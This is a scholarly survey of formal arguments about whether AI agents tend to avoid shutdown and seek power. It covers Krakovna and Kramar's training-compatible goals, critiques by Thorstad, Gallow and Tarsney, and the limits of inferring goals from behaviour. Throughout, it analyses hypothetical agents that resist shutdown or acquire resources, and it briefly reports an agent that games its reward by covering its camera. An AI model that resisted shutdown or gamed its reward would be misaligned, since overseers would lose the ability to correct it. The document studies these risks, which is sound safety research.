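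The note was less critical of his later paper, in which Turner and Tadepalli treated the training process itself as the decision rule, so the networks it produces don't have to optimise the reward. They speculated that different settings would give a highly capable agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

He was harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he cited both papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments" and said that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He objected that counting rearranged rewards is little help in predicting which networks training will produce, though he did not retract the mathematics.

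### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to connect the two in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept Turner's point that the agent may not learn the training reward $\theta^*$, but they assume it learns some goal, represented as a reward function $\theta$, that fits what it did in training.

Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the states the agent visited during training. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set $G_T$ if, in every state in $S_{\text{train}}$, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under that function. The set can contain goals the designers never intended. In the video game CoinRun, the agent gets reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the end of the level. $G_T$ can therefore contain both a reward function for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of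 the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 experiment, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, $s_{\text{new}}$. One action leads with certainty to a shutdown state, $s_{\text{term}}$, which the agent has also never visited, and the other actions keep it running. Some states it can reach by staying on are recurrent, meaning that some policy returns to them repeatedly. For a recurrent state $s_{\text{rec}}$, let $V$ be the expected number of visits when the agent heads there and keeps returning, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. The shutdown state counts as a single visit.

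The proof swaps the rewards of these two states. Suppose shutting down is optimal under $\theta$, and write $r_\theta(s)$ for the reward of state $s$. If $V>1$, then

$$r_\theta(s_{\text{term}})\;\geq\;V\,r_\theta(s_{\text{rec}})\;>\;r_\theta(s_{\text{rec}}),$$

leaving aside the goal that assigns 0 to everything in reach. After the swap, the recurrent state has the larger reward, so staying on is worth at least $V\,r_\theta(s_{\text{term}})$. Shutting down is worth only $r_\theta(s_{\text{rec}})$, so the agent stays on.

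If $n$ recurrent states have $V>1$, there are $n$ such swaps. Different swaps never produce the same goal, because the state that received the shutdown reward is worth more than every other recurrent state, so we can tell from the resulting goal which swap was made. The theorem about retargetable functions then applies within $G_T$, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals.

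More states qualify when the agent is more farsighted. A state in which the agent can remain from its second step onwards has $V=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so it qualifies once $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. If the agent can't get there until its tenth step, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.82.

### The simplifying assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions that they would like later work to relax or test:

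- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough for at least one recurrent state to have $V>1$.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training. This ensures that training has not constrained the rewards being swapped.

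*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the whole family of power-seeking theorems assumes an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards received at separate times.

The shutdown setting also assumes that the agent has never been shut down in training. If it had, $s_{\text{term}}$ would be a visited state, and swapping its reward could produce a goal that no longer fits the agent's behaviour. The theorem therefore does not cover systems that developers train to accept shutdown.

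Another is that the shutdown state pays its reward once, whereas in Turner's models a terminal state pays at every step. Combined with the ban on negative rewards, this has a large effect. Suppose shutdown, a cherry and an apple are each one move away, the agent collects a fruit's reward at every step after reaching it, and $\gamma=0.9$. Each fruit then has $V=10$. The table shows how often staying on is optimal if the three rewards are independent and uniform over the stated range.

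| Range of rewards | Shutdown reward arrives | Staying on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | once | 99.7% |
| 0 to 1 | at every step | 66.7% |
| −1 to 0 | once | 9.7% |
| −1 to 0 | at every step | 66.7% |

In the first row, the tendency is much stronger than the two thirds the theorem guarantees. In the third row, every reward is negative, and shutdown is attractive because it ends the penalties. Designers often give an agent a small penalty per step to make it finish quickly. An agent that learned to treat passing time as bad would fall under the third row, where the prediction reverses.

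The proof also needs a condition that isn't on the list. Krakovna and Kramar say that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states always leaves a goal compatible with training. This can fail if an untried action leads from a visited state to an unvisited one. Suppose that in training Pac-Man could eat a cherry one move away, which pays 5 at every step, or go through a door that he never tried. Behind the door he can choose between a shutdown state that pays 20 once and a room that pays 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the cherry is worth 45 and the shutdown state 16.2, so eating the cherry is optimal and the goal fits his behaviour. If the rewards of the shutdown state and the room are swapped, the room pays 20 at every step and is worth 162. The new goal doesn't fit his behaviour, because an agent with that goal would have gone through the door.

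The argument works if no action leads out of the states visited in training and someone moves the agent somewhere new afterwards. CoinRun meets these conditions, because a player can't walk from a level with the coin at the end to one with the coin elsewhere. It is less clear that the argument works for a system that could have reached the new situation in training but never did.

### How much of the optimality assumption survives

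*The Veto Variable* (2026) says that Krakovna and Kramar move the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility without removing it. This understates what the theorem assumes, because it still assumes optimality too. Krakovna and Kramar define the trained agent as following an optimal policy "on the training data", but the swapping argument uses optimal policies for the learned goal in the new state. The agent no longer has to pursue the training reward, but it must still pursue its learned goal perfectly in a state it has never seen.

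The proof also works for an agent that chooses imperfectly among known outcomes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent, which tends to pick the more valuable option but does not always do so, chooses among shutdown, the cherry and the apple. If it is more likely to shut down than to stay on, the shutdown reward must exceed ten times the reward of either fruit. Swapping the shutdown reward with a fruit's reward then makes staying on more likely, so the counting argument works as before.

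But the agent must prefer more reward to less, which wasn't necessary in Turner and Tadepalli's setting, where even an agent that always picks the worst outcome survives for most utility functions. Here, if shutdown and the two fruits have rewards of 10, 5 and 2 in any order, shutdown is worth at most 10 and a fruit at least 20, so an agent that minimises reward shuts down under all six arrangements. Their general theorem doesn't cover this case, because one visit to the shutdown state is not a relabelled copy of endless visits to a fruit.

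The agent must also know what its actions do. None of the recurrent states appeared in training, yet the proof requires a policy that reaches one of them and keeps returning to it. A trained network would have to generalise well enough to find such a policy on its first attempt. So the theorem relaxes the assumption about which goal the agent has, but leaves open whether a bounded agent could act on that goal in the new environment.

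### Whether all compatible goals are equally likely

The swapping argument shows that goals favouring survival outnumber those favouring shutdown within each orbit. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar must also assume that training picks among compatible goals at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) singles out this assumption and calls it "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward". The assumption implies that a goal favouring shutdown and its swapped version are equally likely to be learned.

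The most damaging argument against premises of this kind comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in his 2024 essay. They were criticizing a different counting argument, about AI systems that deceive their trainers, but their reasoning also applies here. They consider a network trained on a sample of four-digit addition problems. An enormous number of functions give the right answers on the sample, but almost all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail on new problems. Yet such networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

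The example shows that training is much more likely to find some functions than others that fit the data equally well, so the number of functions with some property is poor evidence of what training will find. It doesn't show that trained agents accept shutdown. CoinRun is a smaller example of the same effect. Countless reward functions fit the training levels, including ones that assign arbitrary numbers to every unvisited state, but the agent learned a simple behaviour, running to the end of the level.

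One could try to count settings of the network's weights instead of functions, since many settings can implement the same function. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is invalid and said his own arguments had been about weight settings. Turner doubted that anyone understands the space of weights well enough to do this, because it would require estimating how much of that space produces each kind of behaviour for a given architecture. He thought anyone who could do so could probably also make fundamental advances in the theory of why networks generalise.

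### Rewards built from a few features

Treating every rearrangement of a reward function as a possible goal is a problem even before considering the effects of training. Designers rarely assign a separate number to every state. They reward observable features, such as points scored or dots eaten. Turner pointed out that most rearrangements of such an objective are implausible, because they give one state a high reward and a similar state a low reward with no simple rule to explain the difference. The counting theorem fails for this reason only if designers might choose a goal that favours death but would never choose its swapped versions.

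Features also change which goals are counted. Suppose Pac-Man's reward is $\alpha$ for eating any fruit and $\beta$ for being caught by a ghost. Swapping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives only two goals, one favouring survival and the other death. There are still only two if the maze has a thousand kinds of fruit, because the reward function treats them all alike. Turner noted that coarse enough features can reduce a thousand-to-one tendency to an even split.

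Other features can strengthen the tendency or remove it. In one of his grids, an agent can end up in two places on the left or three on the right, and counting places guarantees only that at least half of the rearrangements favour going right. If reward depends only on the shape that marks each place, with triangles on the left and a circle or a star on the right, the guarantee rises to two thirds. But if reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, and the agent must finish at either $(-1,-1)$ or $(1,1)$, swapping the two weights doesn't change the reward at either place. An agent that goes left before the swap also goes left after it, so there is no general tendency to go right.

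Turner also applied the idea to the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward equal to the weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, he expected training to produce a policy that gathers it and stays alive. If every weight is negative, the policy should learn to get rid of its resources, even if it loses as a result. If every weight is zero, training has no effect and the network soon loses. He remarked that people could have worked this out without the theory. The prediction of power-seeking comes from designers' tendency to choose positive weights and has little to do with rearrangements.

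The choice of features can even remove the tendency. Suppose Pac-Man makes three moves, each left or right, and dies if the first is left. Four sequences of moves begin with left and four with right. If his goal can assign any value to each sequence of button presses, as many goals favour death as survival, because he can keep pressing buttons after he dies. If his goal can depend only on what he sees, it cannot distinguish between the four sequences that begin with left, because they all show the same death screens. The four that begin with right can lead to four different histories, so survival has a four-to-one advantage.

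### What to rearrange in a language model

In a modern language model, it isn't obvious what should play the part of the parameter $\theta$.

One candidate is the reward that developers use in the later stages of training. They often reward a whole written response, which is a sequence of the model's own actions. If the reward could assign any number to any response, the model would be like the Pac-Man whose goal is about button presses, and counting would predict no tendency in either direction. Actual rewards are much narrower. They may depend on whether a program passes its tests or a rater finds the answer helpful, and few rearrangements of such rewards would make sense to a developer. The argument fits better when the model uses software tools to act in an environment and its reward depends on the environment's final state.

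The training text is another candidate. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text written mostly by people. Turner observed that imitation isn't retargetable through a utility function and is biased towards the behaviour in the examples. Different text would produce a different model, but rearranging the same text might not change what the model tends to do. If the words "cherry" and "apple" were swapped throughout the text, the model would swap the two names but otherwise behave the same way.

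Prompts are the easiest part to rearrange, because the network's weights stay fixed. A user who asks an AI agent for a cherry can also ask for an apple. The theorem would then be about the tasks that people give one trained model, and the prediction would be that the model avoids shutdown for most of them. This prediction requires the model's response to a shutdown command to depend on its task. A model that had learned to stop on command during any task would have no prompt-based tendency to resist shutdown, even if it reliably pursued whichever fruit the user requested.

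Turner drew a similar distinction in 2024. He thought it implausible that training a model to predict text, then lightly training it on human preferences, would make it scheme against its developers. But he did worry about people turning models into agents and instructing them to carry out large projects. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on the outcomes of tasks in rich environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, since training for agency might well produce it.

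He had earlier suggested testing retargetability by training agents in a simulated environment with many different reward functions and seeing whether their behaviour changes accordingly. For language models, this would mean training copies of one model with the rewards for different outcomes swapped, including an outcome in which the model is shut down. Recent studies of language models tend to measure something other than retargetability. For example, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, using another model to score responses from 0 to 1 for behaviour such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. These scores can show how often a model behaves that way, but not whether a different reward would have led it to do the opposite.

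## The view that the theorems do not predict a given agent's choices

Several philosophers hold roughly that these theorems are correct but don't help to predict what a particular AI system will do. They argue that developers build agents with particular goals, so what is true of most possible goals may be a poor guide to the agents that will exist. They also argue that avoiding shutdown in a model falls far short of taking power over people.

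### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

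The fear of an AI catastrophe depends on a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would pursue things like money and power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that most people want some money, but few rob banks and very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar argument about countries. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its rivals, since it may place some value on the welfare of their people.

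Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes two meanings of the common remark that a superintelligent agent would have an incentive to gather resources. It could mean that resources would be useful if the agent had them, or that trying to get them is the agent's best choice. Gallow might find it useful to be a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because the time a task takes depends on the agent's ability, even though how much the agent minds spending that time depends on its desires.

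This criticism weakens Bostrom's informal argument more than it weakens the theorems, because optimality probability compares complete courses of action and so already accounts for what an agent gives up to reach a powerful position.

Thorstad makes a different objection, which he calls premise shifting. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He thinks shutdown avoidance matters mainly as an answer to people who say we could switch off an AI that tried to take over. He adds that an agent with more POWER is just better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

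Thorstad is right that no one has proved the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people, which Turner and colleagues offered only as a conjecture. But he interprets the shutdown result too narrowly, because it also covers agents that do not aim to take over. An AI that resists shutdown so that it can make tea is already a problem for an engineer who has found a fault in it.

### A majority of goals and a single agent

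Suppose Pac-Man's utility function assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, so he goes left and dies. Four of the six rearrangements of his utility function would have sent him right, but they do not affect his choice, because an agent maximises the values it actually has. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls this the "motivational inertness of involution", where an involution is a rearrangement made by swapping pairs of values.

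His own example is an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It values shutdown at 3, each of two places in the left room at 2 and each of two places in the right room at 1, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with a 1 would send it right, and swapping the 3 with a 2 could send it left, but we can't predict from either swap what this agent will do.

Thorstad had already considered in 2024 whether the rearrangements might represent the agent's own uncertainty about its reward. He concluded that they could not, because an uncertain agent maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, which already include its uncertainty. The majority of rearrangements must therefore describe other agents that developers could easily have built instead.

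To turn such a majority into a prediction, we need the probability $w(\theta)$ that the agent has each goal $\theta$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{survival})=\sum_{\theta}w(\theta)\,p(B\mid\theta),$$

where $p(B\mid\theta)$ is again the probability that an agent with goal $\theta$ survives. The theorems restrict how $p(B\mid\theta)$ varies across an orbit but provide no information about $w$.

Unequal weights, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge as possible in their footnote, can reverse the majority. Suppose each function that ranks death highest is $r$ times as likely as each function that ranks a fruit highest. With $n$ ways to survive, a maximiser survives with probability $n/(n+r)$.

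| $r$ | Survival, 2 ways to live | Survival, 500 ways to live |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 33.3% |

With two ways to live and $r=4$, four of the six functions still favour survival, but Pac-Man will probably die. With 500 ways to live, death is more likely than survival only if $r$ exceeds 500. A defender of the theorems could therefore argue that the exact weights hardly matter when the majority is large enough.

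But this defence assumes that $r$ stays the same as the number of outcomes grows, and Thorstad gives a good reason to doubt that. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values these outcomes at 1 and −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have valued them the other way round. If he could also blackmail or murder her, a crime would have the highest value in 18 of the 24 rearrangements, up from one of two. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

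To put this in terms of the table, suppose developers have a 90 per cent chance of producing an agent that ranks shutdown highest, however many other outcomes there are. Then $r$ is 18 when there are two ways to stay on and 4,500 when there are 500, but the agent has a 10 per cent chance of staying on in both cases.

Thorstad calls leaving out these weights "designer neutrality". He finds it in an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility function for each. If an agent's concern for a region is at most $c$, and the agent could gain more than $c$ elsewhere by taking that region's resources, it won't leave the region alone. Thorstad replies that designers would presumably give a high weight to the region where humans live, so the agent would prefer to move resources into that region.

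Thorstad's comparison with the old lady is strongest when an agent's training has prepared it for the choice it faces. His upbringing taught him how to treat strangers, but Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that has never visited the shutdown state or the states it would reach by staying on. Its training may have done little to determine how it ranks them, so it might easily have ended up with a swapped ranking. That doesn't make the two rankings equally likely, but it makes Thorstad's confidence harder to justify.

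### Agents that are wise about means and foolish about ends

In Thorstad's "wise fool problem", the theorems describe an agent clever enough to overcome human opposition, yet its goal is just a number attached to each state, and shutdown is often a single state. Thorstad doubts that a simple reinforcement-learning model can represent an agent that weighs the reasons for and against shutting down. Psychologists use such models for much of animal behaviour, but he notes that they capture only part of human thought.

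A defender of the theorems can reply that an MDP describes the agent's environment and goal, not its thought process. The agent may reason in any way before it acts, and the later theorem by Turner and Tadepalli covers many ways of choosing an action. But this reply doesn't explain how a thoughtful agent gets its goals. If the agent values outcomes for reasons, such as the harm they do, many rearrangements of its goals are no longer realistic, just as when rewards depend on a few features.

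A related issue is what Thorstad calls amorality. The theorems don't assume that the agent understands or cares about morality. Existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks that anyone who expects a superintelligence not to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong needs to argue for that. He treats motivation separately and accepts that an agent might understand morality without acting on it. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The thesis implies that an intelligent but amoral agent is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely developers are to build one.

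People who expect bad goals usually point to training failures. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. He accepts that training will produce some faulty goals, but argues that a catastrophe would require much worse ones. The agent would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that the gains it could feasibly make outweighed that harm.

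To illustrate how much modern systems understand, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify the problem, but only weak evidence about what it would do as an agent after long training on that aim.

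Thorstad's standard for a dangerous goal also fits disempowerment better than shutdown. Disempowering humanity would do enormous harm, so a small error in an agent's values wouldn't normally make that worthwhile to the agent. But a maximiser that values shutdown at 5 and finishing its current task at 5.01 will refuse to shut down, while a satisficer with the same values and a threshold of 5 would accept shutdown half the time. So whether a slightly faulty goal matters depends on the agent's decision rule as well as the size of the fault.

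### What random desires do predict

Suppose that we really do know nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow asks what rationality alone would then lead us to expect. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number $D(W)$ to each world $W$, meaning each way that things could turn out. He treats these numbers as random, under three conditions:

1. They all have the same expected value, $\mu$.
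2. Each is distributed symmetrically around $\mu$.
3. Learning some of them tells us nothing about the others.

Gallow proves that if Sia maximises expected utility and has no later choices to make, she is as likely to prefer any option $A$ to any option $B$ as the reverse. We can see why by replacing every $D(W)$ with $2\mu-D(W)$. The new desires are as probable as the old ones and reverse all her preferences.

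In the Pac-Man example, suppose going left means death, and going right means a coin toss decides which of two fruits he gets. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, he goes right only half the time, even though he survives in two of the three outcomes. If he can pick the fruit himself, he goes right two times in three, so the second fruit makes survival more attractive only when he can choose it.

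With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of world $W$ if Sia chooses $A$. If the desires are also normally distributed with the same spread, the standard deviation of $A$'s expected utility is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This equals 1 if $A$ leads to one world for certain, and it falls as $A$ spreads its probability over more worlds. An option with a larger standard deviation is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

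Suppose shutdown leads to one world for certain, and each of two ways of staying on leads to one of two further worlds with equal probability. Sia then chooses shutdown with probability 36.6 per cent and each way of staying on with probability 31.7 per cent. As the consequences of staying on become less certain, the probability that Sia chooses shutdown rises towards 50 per cent. Gallow suggests that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may well leave more to chance than ending its life.

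Gallow's calculation treats the worlds that follow different options as distinct, because Sia might care about which choice she makes. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of π might dislike taking a break to seize resources. Gallow proves that in a one-off decision of this kind with $n$ options, each option will be chosen with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$. Shutdown therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance when there are three options, but the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2 per cent when there are ten.

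When Sia does have later choices, Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. He stresses that having more choices is not the same as surviving or having more power or resources, although they may coincide. Thorstad takes up Gallow's related point that disempowering humans might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The bias towards keeping desires is also in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments first need an account of what promoting a goal is.

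### Where the power-seeking claim holds

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals but reaches a result more favorable to the power-seeking claim. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which it chooses some of the branches and chance determines the others. At each point it has a set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

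Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability, every region of possible utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent. His results compare two positions, $X$ and $Y$, that the agent could move to, and they hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

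| What $X$ offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery available at $Y$, and more | It is more likely to choose $X$ than $Y$ |
| A set of lotteries with all of $Y$'s strictly inside it | It chooses $X$ with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of $Y$'s lotteries, and more | It is at least as likely to choose $X$ as $Y$ |

As an example of the first row, suppose Pac-Man can go right and still come back to the ghost later. He strictly prefers right whenever a fruit is the best outcome, which has probability 2/3. If death is best, he can get it either way, so he goes right half the time. He therefore goes right with probability 5/6 but survives with probability only 2/3, because when death is best he returns to the ghost even if he went right first.

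The second row describes a position that improves the agent's prospects whatever it wants. Suppose shutdown would leave three outcomes equally likely, while staying on would let the agent raise the probability of any one of them to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. Any agent that prefers some of these outcomes to others would then stay on.

Tarsney points out that such an agent would also take risks for power. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, staying on is worth 0.6 and shutdown is worth 1/3. Rather than accept shutdown, it would take up to a 44 per cent risk of an outcome worth 0 for the chance to stay on. This partly answers Gallow's point about the drawbacks of seeking power, because the agent will take some risk for power even though we don't know its goal.

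The third row is closest to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and it guarantees the least. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery and one extra lottery. But going up is better whenever the agent prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and going down is better whenever it prefers 2 to 1, so the extra lottery doesn't change the odds that going down is better.

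Tarsney applies these results to survival. A dead agent cannot act, so only one lottery is available to it. A living agent could usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could produce others as well. So survival falls at least in the first row, and typically in the second. He treats free information the same way, because an agent can always ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money fit the second row if they help with every goal. He admits that all these applications are somewhat idealised.

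He and Gallow differ most on the one about survival. An agent might care whether it is switched off or merely idle, and then death and inactivity are different outcomes. A living agent that does nothing then doesn't get the lottery it would have got by dying. Being able to shut itself down later would restore the first row, but the agent might not have that option.

Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. The earlier choice between certain death and two gambles on the fruits shows how this can happen. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, Pac-Man dies under four of the six rearrangements, but with 10, 5 and 0 he survives under four. Even if every rearrangement is equally likely, we can't say which choice he will probably make without knowing something about the size of the gaps between his utilities.

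Tarsney thinks the results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every possible lottery available, including all those a less powerful position offers. But to seek that position, the agent would have to know that it was within reach and how to get there. Tarsney assumes that the agent always maximises expected utility correctly, so we can't use his theorems to predict when a bounded agent would recognise such an opportunity.

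### What counts as a separate option

All of these comparisons depend on which outcomes count as different. Thorstad uses this in an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent might do nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in.

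Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless, so the threat won't last. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and treat them as a single shutdown state, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

A real Dreamland would have to run on a computer, so an agent that wanted to count sheep for ever would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Thorstad's example rules out this problem by assuming that nothing can force the agent to leave, but developers shouldn't rely on such an easy fix. It is harder to answer the other half of his dilemma and explain why an agent should value two states differently just because a model lists them separately.

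Turner addressed a version of this problem in *MDPs are not subjective*. Critics had objected that his results depended on arbitrary modelling decisions. For instance, one could describe the screen that follows Pac-Man's death as five googolplex different states, and most reward functions would then favour dying. Turner replied that this description makes a factual claim about the agent, and that the claim is false. Once engineers decide what the agent observes and which actions it can take, the environment determines how one state leads to another. If the agent observes the game screen and there is only one "game over" screen, there is only one game-over state.

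In the discussion that followed, a critic raised a more difficult case, in which each state includes a complete record of the agent's past actions and the agent always has the same number of actions available. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, the tree after Pac-Man's death looks just like the tree after a safe turn. All states therefore have equal POWER, although nothing about the ghosts or the fruit has changed. The critic added that the record needn't be explicit, since in some environments one could infer the agent's past actions from the present state of the world.

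Turner agreed that most reward functions on such a tree favour no particular kind of action, for the same reason as the goals about button presses in the earlier example. But if rewards depend only on the rest of the world, as they do for most things people want, adding the record doesn't change which actions are optimal, and the tendency to avoid death returns.

The critic found it implausible that adding a small record to a vast environment could make instrumental convergence disappear. He suggested giving simpler reward functions more weight. Turner wasn't sure that this would restore instrumental convergence, because many simple reward functions refer to the record.

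Turner is right that modellers can't divide up states however they like. But his reply also shows that a correct list of states isn't enough to determine whether agents tend to survive, since the same tree produces that tendency under one distribution of goals but not under another. Trained networks raise a further difficulty, because we can learn from a network's inputs which situations it could tell apart, but not which ones its goals treat differently. A robot's camera might record thousands of slightly different images of the same dark cupboard, but a robot that cares only about being in the cupboard would treat them all as one outcome.

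## Whether an agent's way of deciding can be inferred from its behaviour

The five views differ in how much a forecaster has to know about an agent's decision rule. Turner and Tadepalli only need to know that the rule belongs to a very large family. Someone who models knowledge and search also needs to know which plans the agent considers and how many, and Thorstad's objection implies that a forecaster needs to know the particular agent's goal. Nobody can read these facts directly from a trained neural network. Views that require more of them therefore depend more on some way of finding them out, and the obvious place to start is the agent's behaviour.

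Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infer an agent's reward function from its actions. To do this, they have to assume a decision rule. Actions are evidence about either the reward function or the decision rule once the other is fixed, but inference is difficult when both are unknown.

### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a pair $(p,R)$ of a planner and a reward function. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer who knows the agent's policy $\pi$ knows only that $p(R)=\pi$. This doesn't restrict $R$, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns $\pi$.

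Suppose Pac-Man always takes a cherry when the alternative is death. He might maximise a utility function $u$ that gives the cherry 1 and death 0, or he might minimise $-u$, which gives the cherry −1 and death 0. Offering him more options wouldn't reveal which he does, because $-u$ is always lowest where $u$ is highest, so both rules lead to the same choices. He might also take cherries out of fixed habit, with no goal that affects the choice.

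If we only want to know what Pac-Man will do with his present goal, we needn't choose between the first two. They come apart when someone changes the goal. Suppose an engineer finds the place where he stores his utilities and adds 2 to the number for death:

| Explanation | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises $u$ | cherry | death |
| Minimises $-u$ | cherry | cherry |
| Always takes the cherry | cherry | cherry |

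Power-seeking theorems are about how an agent's choices change when its utilities are rearranged. An agent that accepts shutdown may be a maximiser that ranks shutdown highest, in which case most rearrangements of its utilities would make it refuse. Or it may accept shutdown out of habit, however its utilities are rearranged. We therefore can't tell whether an agent is retargetable by watching it act on a single goal.

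Armstrong and Mindermann worry instead about working out what a person wants, so that a machine can help. They assume that the observer can already predict everything the person will do. A machine that mistook a maximiser of $u$ for a minimiser of $-u$ would work towards the opposite of what the person wanted.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Changing $(p,R)$ into its mirror image takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are also very simple:

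- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- the mirror image of the second pair.

Adding a few lines to a program for $\pi$ is enough to build each of these pairs. No pair that produces $\pi$ can be much simpler than $\pi$, since running the planner on the reward function gives $\pi$ in one short step. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct pair is written as a single character.

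They also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This seems less plausible for some artificial agents. A chess program may consist of a short search procedure and a scoring rule, in which case the true description is about as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity can't identify the true description, because the absurd ones are no more complicated.

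Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that don't come from observation, about either planners or rewards. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational.

### Boltzmann models

The most common assumption in IRL, apart from perfect optimality, is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility. This rules out the minimiser. If Pac-Man takes the cherry 88 per cent of the time and the apple 12 per cent, the cherry must be worth more to him, and the difference in utility divided by the temperature is $\ln(0.88/0.12)\approx2$. We can't infer the difference and the temperature separately, because a difference of 2 at temperature 1 gives the same choices as a difference of 20 at temperature 10.

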